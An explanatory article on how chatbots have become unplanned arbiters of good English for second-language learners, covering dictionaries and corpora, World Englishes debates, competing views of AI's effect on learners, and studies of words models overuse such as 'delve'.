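# Language models as unintended style authorities for second-language learners

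## How language models came to be consulted about good English

People who write in a second language need a way to check whether a sentence is right. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, many of them have asked a chatbot. Chatbots run on large language models, which are programs that have learned from very large amounts of text how to produce more of it. These models correct grammar, suggest words, soften emails and rewrite whole essays, and many users treat the result as settling what counts as good English. A source that people treat this way is a style authority. Dictionaries and teachers were given that role, but language models acquired it without anyone planning it.

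The influence matters most for second-language (L2) learners, who are still learning a language other than their first (L1). It also reaches other non-native writers, including professionals who have written excellent English for decades. Most of the research concerns English.

A learner who has written "We need to discuss about the plan" may wonder whether it is right. Everyone will understand the sentence, but in standard English "discuss" takes its object directly. The learner could not work this out from general principles, since "talk about the plan" and "a discussion about the plan" are both fine. It is a matter of usage, meaning what the speakers and writers of a language do and expect of each other.

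Learners often ask whether a phrase is idiomatic, that is, whether a fluent speaker would put it that way. They also ask about collocation, the tendency of certain words to occur together, which makes "heavy rain" normal and "strong rain" odd. Other questions concern register, the variety of language that suits a situation. A learner who has corrected "discuss about" to "discuss" might still wonder whether the verb is too stiff for a message to a friend. The *Oxford Advanced Learner's Dictionary* entry for "discuss" labels it "rather formal" beside "talk".

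### What the older authorities showed

The same entry answers the original question and gives grounds for its answer. Oxford's lexicographers concede that people sometimes say "discuss about something", but add that the phrase is "still considered incorrect by most people, teachers and in exams". This tells a learner who will object, and the word "still" leaves open that they may one day stop. *Common mistakes learners make* (2013), a post on a language blog, quotes an earlier, blunter version of the note that began "You cannot say". Today's entry keeps that wording further down, in a box on synonyms.

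Lexicographers arrive at such notes by watching what people write. In *Protest the cuts!*, a post on the Cambridge Dictionary blog, McIntosh (2015) points out that thirty years earlier most British readers would not have understood his title, because they protested *against* things. The American pattern spread, and Cambridge changed its label from "US" to "especially US". McIntosh also found around a million Google hits for phrases like "discussed about the issue", mostly, it seemed, from people whose first language was not English. He thought it was too early to accept "discuss about", but said Cambridge was monitoring it.

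McIntosh had also met the phrase as a teacher in Italy. A teacher can explain where a mistake comes from, which a dictionary entry cannot do. McIntosh traced this one to a logical analogy with "talk about", reinforced by an Italian verb that requires a preposition, though his students went on saying it. A native-speaking friend usually offers less, often just a feeling that the phrase sounds wrong, but the learner at least knows who is judging it.

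Other tools supplied evidence and left the judgment to the user. A corpus is a searchable collection of texts, and a concordancer lists every line in which a phrase occurs. Interpreting those lines takes some skill, since a user who does not consider who wrote them can mistake a million hits for proof that a phrase is correct. For example, one page of Ludwig, a commercial sentence-search tool, shows an AI verdict that "discuss about" is incorrect beside an example of the phrase from a scientific text. Grammar checkers instead supplied a judgment, flagging a phrase and at best naming a rule.

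Machine translation came closest to what chatbots now do. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026), a study of first-language traces in research writing, reports that neural translation gave non-native researchers whole sentences of near-fluent English that varied less than native writing. The translation tools did not explain their wording, and users either accepted a sentence or rejected it.

*Writing in the AI era*, a position paper on L2 writing, argues that the arrival of generative AI changed the kind of help writers could get. Dictionaries, corpora and model texts, it says, help writers make choices but do not usually make the choices for them, whereas AI produces text that a writer can adopt almost unchanged. Machine translation blurs this distinction because it also produces text for the writer. But a chatbot can also explain its wording, answer follow-up questions and adjust the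 tone on request, and this combination, which translation systems lacked, makes it feel like someone to consult.

### Whose English counts

When any of these authorities rejects "discuss about", the standard is the English of native speakers, mostly educated British and American ones. Linguists have long disputed whether it should be. *World Englishes in English Language Teaching* starts from Braj Kachru's model, the usual way to classify the world's Englishes. Kachru placed countries such as Britain and the United States, where English is the dominant native language, in an inner circle. His outer circle contains countries such as India and Singapore, where English is a second language with an established public role. In the expanding circle, which includes China and Japan, people learn English as a foreign language.

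Critics of the native-speaker norm hold that inner-circle English should not be the default for everyone. *Overview of Varieties of English* argues that learners do not necessarily benefit from it, because the English they need day to day may be another variety they are already comfortable with. For example, an engineer in Jakarta who writes mainly to colleagues in Seoul gains little from sounding like a Londoner. The broader position, called Global Englishes, is that English has many legitimate varieties, including those of people who did not grow up with it. Defenders of the norm give a mostly practical reply, also found in the Oxford note, that examiners and teachers apply the stricter standard and learners who ignore it lose marks.

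Learner corpora provide evidence on some of this dispute. A learner corpus is a searchable collection of texts by language learners, recorded with details such as first language and level. *Detecting innovations in a parsed corpus of learner English* (Schneider and Gilquin, 2018) compares a learner corpus of essays by university students from 16 first-language backgrounds with English from five places where it is an established second language (Singapore, the Philippines, Jamaica, India and Hong Kong) and with a large body of written British English.

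| Collection | Size in words | "Discuss about" | Per million words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner essays | 3.7 million | 43 | 11.6 |
| Five second-language varieties | about 5 million | 35 | 7 |
| Written British English | 90 million | 7 | 0.08 |

Raw counts can mislead, since students may simply write "discuss" more often than other people. Schneider and Gilquin therefore measured how strongly the two words attract each other. They divided the number of times the pair occurs by the number expected if words fell at random:

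O/E = (occurrences of the pair × size of corpus) / (occurrences of word 1 × occurrences of word 2)

The attraction figure for "discuss about" is about 66 in the learner essays and 1.8 in the British texts, or some 36 times higher among learners. It is higher still in the second-language varieties, at about 84. Editing probably explains part of the gap, because most of the British texts had been through a publisher and none of the essays had.

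"Discuss about" turns up independently in both kinds of non-native English, which led Schneider and Gilquin to suspect a general habit of mind, such as analogy with "discussion about", more than interference from any one first language. They contrast it with "inherent to", which French-speaking students seem to carry over from *inhérent à*. Traditionally, "discuss about" is called an innovation when an Indian speaker says it and an error when an Italian student does. Schneider and Gilquin cite the linguist Ulrike Gut, for whom the label "error" has "an attitudinal and political rather than a linguistic basis". Their own method of counting can show that a pattern is systematic, but not that anybody finds it acceptable. Teachers and examiners still have to mark such phrases right or wrong, a problem taken up by Chen, Harrison and Weekly, who work with a corpus of Chinese students' English.

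Learner corpora can also track change. *Diachronic learner corpus research* uses a purpose-built collection to follow features of learner English, including Americanization and spelling, across 25 years. It warns that a change may reflect the evolution of English itself or how people acquire a foreign language. Since 2022, chatbots have been another possible cause. A corpus contains the text that learners handed in, and nobody can tell which sentences a chatbot supplied unless the compilers recorded it.

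### How a model comes to have a style

A model has no entry for "discuss" and no editor who ruled on it. Its English comes out of training, in two main stages.

In the first stage of training, engineers split huge quantities of text into words and fragments of words, and the model predicts each piece from the pieces before it. After each prediction, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the actual next piece would get a higher probability another time. In edited prose, "We need to discuss" often continues with "the" or "how" and hardly ever with "about". After enough adjustments, the model continues the phrase the same way, although nobody has given it a rule about transitive verbs.

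The English a model learns depends on whose text it was trained on. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* says that training collections lean heavily toward English, particularly Standard American English, and *Writing in the AI era* likewise describes the material as mainly standardized and Anglophone. Both cite earlier publications for this rather than measuring it themselves. If they are right, models start out with something like the inner-circle norm without any developer having taken a side in the linguists' dispute.

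A program with only this training continues text but does not reliably answer requests, so developers add a second stage, preference training. Raters compare several answers to the same request and pick the one they prefer, and developers then adjust the model to make answers like the preferred ones more probable. Raters judge whole answers, for helpfulness, accuracy or tone, but if they also favor a certain polish, the model moves toward that too. This stage may be one source of the words that models overuse, such as "delve", and nobody in the process checks whether those words belong in a sixteen-year-old's essay.

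In an interview for Newsworthy's *How AI is shaping the skills, tone and vocabulary*, Katy Gero, a researcher in human-computer interaction, stresses that human choices, data filtering and company decisions all shape language models. Companies do design for tone. ChatGPT's spoken voices, for example, come with descriptions such as "easygoing and versatile". The models' authority on English is unintended in the narrower sense that developers set out to build a helpful assistant, and the standard of usage that learners take from it is a by-product.

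That standard reaches learners by three routes. The simplest is a direct question. If a learner asks about "discuss about", a model will very likely give Oxford's answer, because warnings against the phrase are common in the kind of text it learned from. But the model generates its explanation too, so the explanation is not a record of how it reached the answer. Unless the chatbot searches the web and links to a source, the learner has no stated authority to check, comparable to Oxford's "teachers and in exams".

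A model's advice is less visible when it revises a text. A learner who asks it to make "We need to discuss about the plan" sound more professional might get back "I'd like to set aside time to review the plan". The revision removes the faulty "about", but it also replaces "we", "need" and "discuss", which were all correct. Nothing in the new sentence shows which change corrected an error and which were only stylistic.

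Finally, people pick up wording from what they read and hear, including model output. In the Newsworthy article, a student who learned English in Japan and Melbourne writes that he practiced for internship interviews with ChatGPT for months, then noticed its tone, its pauses and some of its vocabulary in his own speech. He had wanted interview practice and did not expect the chatbot to reshape his English. This is one person's recollection, with no earlier recording for comparison.

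### Who asks, and for what

Most figures on how many learners consult models about language are indirect. More than a billion people use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), and writing is among the leading uses. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people who mainly use a language other than English make up over half of active users. That figure is based on the language of messages, so it leaves out learners who type in English for practice and includes people who never write in English. According to a United Nations University article on research into ChatGPT messages, two-thirds of writing requests are to change text that the user supplied, by editing, critiquing or translating it. One of its examples, "Rewrite this email to make it more formal", is in effect a question about register.

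Times Higher Education's *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds* (2026) reports that, in a poll of more than 6,000 students at seven UK universities, 32% of non-native English speakers used generative AI daily and another 34% weekly. Across all respondents, 32% did not use it for their studies. *It is a temptation to get it to do the work…* (Gow and Illingworth, 2026), an early account of the same project, gives the share of non-users as 30% and contrasts it with the media story that everyone is using AI. Yet the *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* by HEPI, a British think tank, describes use as near universal among the 1,054 full-time undergraduates it questioned. The surveys sampled different groups of students, and it is hard to say which is more accurate. The heavy use among non-native speakers is more relevant here, though it includes every purpose from debugging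 code to checking prepositions.

There is less data from outside Britain. Breaking News English's *Students using A.I. over humans to learn English*, a lesson based on a Duolingo survey of more than 4,700 learners in Japan, reports that the number using AI tools rose by over 80% in 2024. Duolingo sells a language-learning app, and the growth rate doesn't show how many learners used these tools before the increase.

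Professionals also use language models on their English. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) cites two surveys of researchers from early 2025. In a survey by the publisher Wiley, 38% used AI tools for proofreading and preparing papers for publication. In one by Springer Nature, 28% had used them for editing and 8% for translation. These figures mix native and non-native writers, but an analysis of published papers suggests that AI-assisted writing is *Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025). Teachers, an older authority on English, have started using AI too. The British Council's *Seven strategies to help school leaders effectively integrate AI into English education* (2026) cites research in which 76% of English teachers reported using AI tools and only 20% felt they had enough training. Research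 also lags behind use. Fang and Han (2025) reviewed 71 papers in *On the nascency of ChatGPT in foreign language teaching and learning* and found gaps in both concepts and methods.

The closest view of learners themselves comes from group discussions that a researcher at Jisc, the British education-technology body, held with 77 international students for *Student Perceptions 2025* (2025). Most of the students were Chinese, and all were preparing for degrees at the University of Manchester. They described constantly using AI to correct grammar, refine vocabulary, restructure sentences and translate technical terms. Some also used it to check the flow and tone of their writing, and others to explore the nuances of English words. Alongside ChatGPT and Grammarly, they used Chinese tools such as DeepSeek, Doubao and Youdao Writing, so even within one classroom the advice came from several companies'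 models. Their biggest fear was losing the language skills they had come to Britain to build, and a small number avoided AI or strictly limited their use of it for that reason. A few checked ChatGPT's answers against DeepSeek's.

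## Four views of models as guides to English

Researchers disagree about whether it is good for learners to take their English from language models, and most of what they write falls under four views. Supporters of the leveling view think models give everyone the editing and advice that only some writers could afford. Supporters of the imposed-norm view object that models treat one standard as the correct one and edit out other legitimate kinds of English. On the poor-sample view, model prose is a peculiar register that no community writes, so it misleads even learners who want the standard. On the continuity view, the influence of models is small, or at least no newer than that of grammar checkers and machine translation. Some people hold more than one of these views.

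### Help that only some could afford

The case for leveling is that chatbots remove part of an unfair disadvantage by correcting and advising on English for little or no money. Universities and journals demand good English from people who did not grow up with it, and meeting that demand takes time, money or a helpful native-speaking friend. People who lack all three fall behind for reasons unrelated to the quality of their ideas.

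Amano, Ramírez-Castañeda and colleagues (2023) measured this burden in *The manifold costs of being a non-native English speaker in science*. They surveyed 908 environmental scientists of eight nationalities in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. They chose countries that differed in average English proficiency and, separately, in income, because a researcher may skip a conference for lack of money rather than lack of English. The table's figures for reading, writing and rejection compare researchers who had published only one paper in English.

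| | Native speakers | Moderate-proficiency countries | Low-proficiency countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra time to read a paper in English | baseline | 46.6% | 90.8% |
| Extra time to write a paper in English | baseline | 50.6% | 29.8% |
| Extra time to prepare a talk in English | baseline | 93.7% | 38.0% |
| Have had a paper rejected over its English | 14.4% | 38.1% | 35.9% |
| Often or always told to improve the English when revising | 3.4% | 42.5% | 42.6% |

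For a doctoral student, the extra reading time alone could come to 19 working days a year. When Amano and colleagues asked the non-native speakers how long the same reading or writing would take in their first language, the estimates were shorter than the native speakers' times, so they were not simply slower workers.

In the survey, Japanese researchers tended to pay professional editors, while researchers from moderate-proficiency countries tended to ask for editing as a favor. Those from Bangladesh and Nepal, where English proficiency and incomes are low, did neither for most of their papers. A free tool would matter most to this group. Amano and colleagues conclude that journals and universities should allow appropriate use of AI for proofreading.

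All these figures are the surveyed researchers' own estimates. The survey classed people by their country's average English proficiency rather than their own, which may be why the low-proficiency group reported less extra writing time than the moderate one. It also missed anyone who had given up on research because of English, so Amano and colleagues think it understates the problem.

Scholars disagree about whether non-native writers are at a special disadvantage. Hyland (2016), in *Academic publishing and the myth of linguistic injustice*, argues that crudely dividing writers into native and non-native demoralizes non-native writers and hides the struggles of inexperienced native speakers. Flowerdew (2019), in *The linguistic disadvantage of scholars who write in English as an additional language*, quotes Hyland's claim that "academic English is no one's first language" and replies that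 the extra burden on non-native writers had always seemed self-evident to him.

The survey partly supports each of them. About one native speaker in seven had had work rejected over English after a single paper, and experienced non-native researchers spent no extra time writing, as Hyland's account would predict. But the rejection rate was two and a half times higher for non-native speakers, and Amano and colleagues suspect that the experienced group looks equal because those who struggled had left. Non-native researchers also don't seem short of work to publish. According to *Language, economic and gender disparities widen the scientific productivity gap*, those in early and mid-career publish more than native speakers when papers in other languages are counted.

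It is harder to show that models have reduced the disadvantage second-language writers face. In *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?*, Kousha and Thelwall (2025) tracked 12 words associated with models in six scholarly databases and called the rapid uptake of models "a welcome development" that lowers the language barrier. Their counts establish the uptake, but not that the barrier fell for anyone. Kousha and Thelwall also acknowledge that they cannot tell text a model generated from text it edited, or from text by people who have adopted the style.

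*Conversion Without Redistribution* (2026) looks for the benefit in publication records. It compares writing-heavy fields, such as marketing, with those where mathematics or equipment matters more, such as condensed matter physics. From 2022 to 2023, the share of first authors from poorer countries rose 3.67 percentage points more in the writing-heavy fields than in the others. From 2022 to 2024, the difference was 2.85 points. Total output from those countries showed no stable gain. The paper's explanation is that a model can help turn finished research into a publishable paper but cannot supply data, funding, contacts or a reputation. The records do not show who used a model, so even the gain in first authorship may have another cause.

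Hyland himself now cautiously considers the leveling argument in *Writing in the AI era*. He applies it to students, especially those whose first language uses a different script, such as Arabic or Thai, and who must manage unfamiliar spelling, vocabulary and academic conventions at the same time. If a model does some of the surface work, they can give more attention to their own argument. He adds that access to AI is very uneven, and that a student can hand in fluent text without gaining a better command of the subject.

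### One English presented as correct

Critics of the native-speaker norm, who start from the Global Englishes position, see a drawback to this help. They argue that models treat departures from standard American English as mistakes without indicating that the correction depends on a choice among standards. Learners therefore mistake one group's convention for a fact about English and give up wording that worked.

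Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and English language teaching*, attribute the problem partly to the surplus of native English in the training text and partly to the statistical procedure, which favors dominant forms. In one of their examples, they asked ChatGPT to judge an essay from a World Englishes perspective, and it still marked "hand phone" as an error. The phrase is a Korean English term for a mobile phone that readers in Seoul would easily understand.

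Ugwuanyi (2026), in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, also considers the raters who take part in preference training. He argues that companies instruct raters to put correctness and consistency first, and that by following these instructions, raters come to accept a standard by which their own English is inferior. He bases this part of his argument on theory and does not report asking any raters about it.

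Gruber (2026) makes the most direct attack on the leveling view. Her chapter's title, *AI Will Empower Non-Native English Writers to Master "Standard Academic English"*, states the idea she rejects, as the chapter is part of a collection called *Bad Ideas About AI and Writing*. Gruber accepts that models seem to equalize, since they let people anywhere produce English that is hard to tell from an educated native speaker's, but she objects to using that as the measure of equality. She points out that Grammarly presents every suggestion as the only correct way to write, and that second-language writers may not notice when a tool corrects something that was never wrong. Unusual phrasing also tends to vanish, because it is rare in the training text.

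She would like models to comment on clarity as well as grammar, and developers to train them on English that non-native speakers have written to each other. Until then, she suggests that students separate the corrections that affect clarity from those that only enforce a rule. The correction of "discuss about" would belong to the second group.

Gruber's evidence about models themselves is weaker because it relies on ChatGPT's account of its own habits, which doesn't reliably show what it does to a student's essay. In July 2024 she asked ChatGPT whether it was prescriptive about academic writing, and it answered that it followed the conventions of academic English but was flexible. She warns that such answers only reflect patterns in the training data, then closely examines this one for its assumptions about non-native speakers.

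She also briefly concedes that a uniform style might suit academic writing in fields like the natural sciences. An ecologist reporting on soil samples has less of a voice to lose than a student writing about her grandmother. Amano and colleagues measured the burdens in those scientific fields, so the two arguments may conflict less often than their conclusions suggest.

It is also unclear how much models are to blame. *Generative AI and linguistic diversity in academic writing and publishing* (Ugwuanyi, Mair and colleagues, 2026) presents a written discussion among five scholars. One of them, Iker Erdocia, works in Dublin and writes "avail of something", as Irish people do. Both AI writing assistants and the human reviewers of his papers flag the phrase. Erdocia thinks academic publishing excluded other Englishes long before AI, and that models are unlikely to reverse this. He also thinks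 models can be particularly helpful to early-career and multilingual researchers, who have to meet the standard anyway. Another participant, Christian Mair, thinks the norm has become even narrower than most critics say. In his experience, models cannot keep up British spelling for more than a few paragraphs.

### Prose that no community writes

The poor-sample view is that a model is a bad guide even for a learner who wants only standard American English. People learn usage from examples, and examples teach well only if they are a fair sample of how some group of people writes. Because of how models are trained, their prose can be correct in every sentence and still combine words and constructions at rates that no group of writers would produce. Learners cannot detect this problem by looking for errors.

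A sentence like "This underscores the pivotal role of teamwork" is fine on its own, but a student who reads something like it at the end of every model answer may conclude that this is how English essays end.

Dentella, Huang and colleagues (2025) offer some support in *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human*. They found that ChatGPT successfully adapts its style to different registers but still favors nouns over verbs, whereas people rely more on verbs and what verbs express, such as tense. A learner who asks for a different register would get one, but the text would still favor nouns.

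Godwin-Jones (2024), in *Generative AI, Pragmatics, and Authenticity in Second Language Learning*, gives a more philosophical version. People learn to apologize or refuse by living among others and seeing how they react. A model has only the wording, so it may be able to produce the formulas for an apology but not determine when one is due. Godwin-Jones cites studies that found ChatGPT too polite, too formal and too wordy, and he worries that its speed and lack of hesitation still make it sound authoritative.

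The argument from lived experience is weaker than it seems. A system could in principle reproduce how people apologize without having been sorry, and one study he cites found that ChatGPT mostly did as well as people once the testers told it how the speakers felt. The studies he relies on also tested models now several generations old. Support for the view has to come from measured differences between model and human prose.

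Crosthwaite (2026), in *Is DDL dead yet?*, describes an experiment in which he and his colleagues had GPT write student essays and compared them with essays by people. (DDL is data-driven learning, in which students work out usage from corpus examples.) The human writers hedged and engaged the reader more. The researchers then changed the prompt to ask for more hedges, more questions to the reader and several other features that had been scarce. In many cases GPT then used these devices more than the human writers did, often in a formulaic way. Crosthwaite concludes that learners who treat such essays as models of academic style may pick up distorted habits, and that the distortion will depend on the prompt.

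That last point also weakens the view a little. If the style changes so much with the instructions, "model prose" is not one register, and a finding about it may reflect the prompt used. Crosthwaite has also given up part of his earlier case for corpora. In 2023 he recommended them because real people had written the text, but anyone who collects text from the web today will collect AI output too. The corpus linguist Pérez-Paredes argues that corpora still offer traceable evidence, meaning that a learner can look up where an example came from.

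A more awkward objection is that some people do write this way. In 2024 the investor Paul Graham posted that "delve" in an email was a sign that ChatGPT had written it. Ugwuanyi collects the replies, many from Nigerians who said they had learned such words at school and used them in formal writing long before AI. Another person pointed out that people who learn English largely from written sources naturally use bookish words. In a large news corpus, Ugwuanyi found that "delve into" was most frequent in several Asian varieties of English, including Malaysian and Indian. Nigeria and Ghana were not among the leaders, so the popular story that ChatGPT got the word from Nigerian raters looks doubtful.

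Defenders of the poor-sample view can answer that a register is a mixture of features, and that a community may say "delve" without otherwise writing like a chatbot. That seems right, but a critic who finds a word unnatural may just not know the people who use it.

### An old influence in a new program

The continuity view contains two claims that are easy to confuse. One is that models change people's English very little. The other is that older software was already changing whatever models do change.

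*Checking grammar and grammar checkers* (Curzan, 2014) is good evidence for the second claim and against the first. Curzan opens with a sentence containing the words "which opens this chapter", and Microsoft Word marks it with a green squiggly line and suggests "that" instead of "which". She calls Word's grammar checker "arguably the most powerful prescriptive language force in the world". A best-selling usage guide sold a few million copies, while hundreds of millions of people had Word, with the checker switched on by default. Many writers did not know how to turn it off or lacked the confidence to ignore it. Because the advice had no named author, they could mistake it for neutral fact. Nearly everything that critics now say about the authority of chatbots was also true of Word's grammar checker.

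Hyland, in *Writing in the AI era*, feels that teachers have been through this before. He recalls that word processors, spellcheckers, concordancers and machine translation each arrived amid optimism and unease, and that teachers gradually absorbed most of them into their teaching. Pegrum (2025), in *From revolution to evolution*, argues similarly from a longer list of technologies, from radio to mobile phones, all of which failed to transform education as promised. He expects generative AI to bring gradual change too. This is a reasonable forecast for schools, but it doesn't carry over easily to language. Television, for example, could spread new expressions even though it did not replace teachers. Hyland also doesn't see AI as entirely continuous with earlier tools, because a tool that writes whole essays seems to him to carry risks of a different order.

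Better evidence comes from *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, in which researchers trained a classifier to guess the first language of a paper's author. The classifier's performance fell most between papers written before neural networks and those written while neural machine translation was spreading. If chatbots had caused non-native writing to lose its traces of other languages, the largest drop should have come after 2022. But when the researchers had a language model rewrite papers from each period, the traces weakened further in every period, so the older tools had not removed all of them.

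Translation software may not fully explain the earlier drop either. Amano and colleagues found relatively low use of machine translation in every country they surveyed in 2021. Their respondents were environmental scientists, whereas the classifier's papers came from open preprint servers and computational linguistics, so both findings could be true.

### Where the views part

Leveling and the imposed norm are often two descriptions of the same edit. If a model standardizes a Nepali ecologist's English and the paper gets past the reviewers, she has gained access by conforming. Hyland describes this as a tension between access and conformity. Both sides can accept these facts, and their hopes are similar, since Amano and colleagues also want science to embrace more languages. They differ over whether to help people meet the standard, which works for the paper she has to publish this year,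 or to persuade reviewers to relax it, which would be fairer to everyone but could take decades.

In the imposed-norm view, the problem is that models write standard English, and in the poor-sample view, it is that they write an English nobody uses. These views are compatible if the first concerns grammar and vocabulary and the second concerns style. A Korean student could replace "hand phone" with the standard American term and, in the same revision, pick up a habit of using "pivotal" that few Americans share. The continuity view is also compatible with the imposed-norm view. Gruber's own examples include Grammarly, and if the bias is older than chatbots, removing chatbots would not eliminate it.

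The poor-sample view does conflict with the leveling view. A human editor's help is valuable because readers cannot see it. If readers recognize a model's style and think less of the writer, the model's free editing is worth much less than a human editor's paid help.

Corpus data cannot settle two remaining moral questions. The first is whether requiring native-like English of people whose meaning is already clear is unjust or merely inconvenient for them. The second is how much a learner's own wishes should count. Most critics would presumably respect the choice of a learner who knowingly asks for American English, but it is less obvious what to make of a learner who never knew there were other options.

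The factual disputes are easier to test. It would be evidence against the leveling view if non-native writers with ready access to models still had their papers rejected or sent back over language as often as they did in 2021, or if the gains went mainly to people who could already pay an editor.

The imposed-norm view would be much weaker if models, given an ordinary request, kept "hand phone" and "avail of" or explained who might object to them. *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* (2026) reports that standard prompts erased about 10% of the cultural markers in texts from different varieties of English, and that explicit instructions to preserve the markers reduced this loss by 29% without sacrificing meaning. At least some of the loss is therefore avoidable, but models still remove markers by default, and learners have to know that there is something worth keeping before they can ask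 a model to keep it.

The poor-sample view would be weakened if model texts fell within the normal range of human texts in the same register. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) show how to check this in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*. They had models write counterparts to the texts in a corpus of contemporary British English, measured where the two sets differed most, and repeated the comparison in Czech. Even if model texts fell outside the human range, the harm to learners would depend on whether learners retain what they read.

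On the continuity view, trends already under way would have continued after 2022. *Large language models reshape the language of science* (2025) notes that scientific English has long been changing in its own direction, so comparing word counts before and after is not enough. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) therefore examines whether the rate and direction of change shifted, using more than 600,000 abstracts. It finds shifts that go beyond a few fashionable words, which counts against the continuity view. The paper acknowledges that translation tools and changing editorial habits may have contributed, and the abstracts were written by scientists in general, not specifically by learners.

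## How the English that models write differs from other English

To test the poor-sample view, researchers count words and constructions in text that models write on their own. They compare these counts with counts from human text on the same subject, because an essay about sleep will contain the word "sleep" whoever writes it.

### How researchers find overused words

A marker word is one that models use far more often than people did before chatbots. The best-known example is "delve", which people on social media noticed in the abstracts of research papers. Instead of relying on such observations, Juzek and Ward (2024) set three conditions in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*. A word had to have become much more frequent in biomedical abstracts between 2020 and 2024, the increase had to lack an obvious explanation, and ChatGPT (GPT-3.5, from 2022) had to use the word more than the human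 authors did when it wrote abstracts for the same papers. The second condition removed "omicron", and the third removed "mash", which had become ten times more frequent although ChatGPT does not overuse it. Twenty-one words passed, including "delves", which rose from 0.21 to 14.38 occurrences per million words.

This procedure depends on people deciding which increases have an explanation, so it would be hard to repeat in dozens of languages. The split-text method needs less judgment. Researchers give a model the first half of a text written before chatbots were common, ask it to continue, and compare the result with the second half that a person wrote. If a word appears much more often in the model's continuations than in the human ones, the topic is unlikely to be the reason.

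Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, measures the difference with a log prevalence ratio. He looks at a stretch of 12 words in each continuation and records only whether the word occurs there, so that a continuation that repeats a word counts once. He then calculates the word's prevalence separately for the model's continuations and the human ones, and takes the natural logarithm of the ratio:

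prevalence = (continuations containing the word + ½) / (all continuations + 1)

log prevalence ratio = ln (prevalence in model text / prevalence in human text)

As an invented example, suppose "crucial" occurs in 40 of 1,000 model continuations and 4 of 1,000 human ones. The prevalences are 40.5/1,001 and 4.5/1,001. The first is 9 times the second, so the score is the natural logarithm of 9, or about 2.2. A word that both use equally often scores 0, and a word the model uses less often scores below 0. The added half prevents division by zero when people never used a word. If "crucial" had occurred in none of the human continuations, the ratio would be 40.5 to 0.5, or 81, and the score would be about 4.4.

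For English, Juzek used GPT-4.1 mini, a model from 2025, and 100,000 news sentences from 2020 and 2021. "Additionally" came first on his list, with 421 model continuations against no human ones. "Emphasize" came second, with 5,180 against 16, which gives a score of 5.75. "Introspective" also made the top ten, with 24 against none. Readers would probably notice "emphasize", which occurs in about one in 19 passages, but few would notice "introspective", which occurs in 24 of 100,000. A word with a high score is therefore typical of the model, but learners may not meet it often.

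### Why models overuse them

Juzek and Ward found the 21 words far more often in ChatGPT's abstracts than in several likely sources of training data, including news, Wikipedia and research abstracts. This suggests that ChatGPT does not use the words so often simply because they are common in its training data. The researchers could not check the actual data, because companies do not publish it.

Juzek and Ward also found evidence that the later stages of training moved Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023, toward the kind of English that ChatGPT writes. Meta released one version trained only to predict text and another with further training as a chatbot, including preference training. Juzek and Ward measured how uncertain each version was about the next word in human abstracts and in ChatGPT's rewrites of them. The two kinds of text were about equally hard for the prediction-only version (1.62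 and 1.63 on their scale), but ChatGPT's text was easier for the chatbot version (0.89, against 1.05 for the human abstracts).

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, then applied the split-text method to the prediction-only and chatbot versions of Llama 3.2 (2024), using 9,853 biomedical abstracts. "Nuanced" occurred 0.6 times per million words in the prediction-only version's continuations and 51.4 times in the chatbot version's. The verb "underscore" went from 4.3 to 124.9. The chatbot version used 814 words significantly more often than the prediction-only version did, and it also used 813 of them more often than the human authors did. This is good evidence that much of the overuse comes from later training. But later training also includes practice on sample instructions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preference training.

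Juzek and Ward imitated the raters' task. They recruited 400 people in countries like those where companies often hire raters, 90% of them in Africa and the rest in Southeast Asia. Participants chose one abstract from each pair that Llama had written from the same notes. The two were about equally long, but one contained many of the suspect words and the other few. Participants chose the abstract with more suspect words 52.4% of the time. This slight preference could still have a large effect, because training on many comparisons can amplify it.

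The result is weaker than its significance test suggests, because the test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, although each participant supplied up to 20 of them. Juzek and Ward also ran an analysis that allows for differences between participants and between abstracts, but for that analysis they report only that the figure is well above zero. The relevant comparison is with 50%. Their published numbers put the preference about one and a half standard errors above 50%, which could easily be chance. An earlier experiment in their 2024 paper, with 201 participants in India, found no significant preference either way.

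It is also unclear why raters would favor these words. Ugwuanyi's news corpus makes it doubtful that ChatGPT got "delve" from the English of Nigerian raters. Juzek and Ward also found no support for that explanation when they looked for their 21 words in corpora of national varieties of English. However, most of those corpora contain only about a million words, too few to conclude much from about a rare verb.

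The two experiments do not support this explanation. In the first, the Indian participants tended to reject abstracts that had "delve" in the first sentence, possibly because they had heard that it was a sign of ChatGPT. Because of this reaction, Juzek and Ward removed every abstract containing "delve" or any of the other 20 words from the later experiment. That experiment also had no raters from Britain or the United States for comparison, so it cannot show that region matters.

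Juzek and Ward offer two other explanations. Raters tend to be young, and almost all of the overused words were already spreading before chatbots, so models may be speeding up a change that younger people had started. Alternatively, hurried raters who skim unfamiliar text may take certain words as a sign of quality. The experiment could not test the second explanation well because it excluded 187 of the 400 participants, mostly for failing attention checks, and they may have been the ones most like hurried raters.

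### The same habits in other languages

Models also overuse certain words in other languages. Juzek repeated his procedure in 34 languages and found that words with similar meanings kept reappearing. Verbs meaning "emphasize" or "highlight" were among the 200 most overused words in 24 of the languages, including *betonen* in German, *subrayar* in Spanish and *sottolineare* in Italian. Nouns meaning "importance" or "priority" appeared on the lists for 20 languages, and adjectives meaning "innovative" on the lists for 18. He drew up each list from news in that language alone, so the overlap does not come from translating an English list. He matched the words using Google Translate, with informal checks by proficient speakers, but a separate automatic comparison of meanings also found more similarity than chance would produce.

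Juzek suggests that a model's preferences in English may carry over to its other languages. Developers may use the same later training for all of a model's languages, English dominates the training text, and a model represents words with similar meanings in similar ways across languages. A preference for "emphasize" could then become a preference for *betonen* even if no German speaker expressed it. If he is right, people who learn German or Turkish from a chatbot are partly learning English-language habits.

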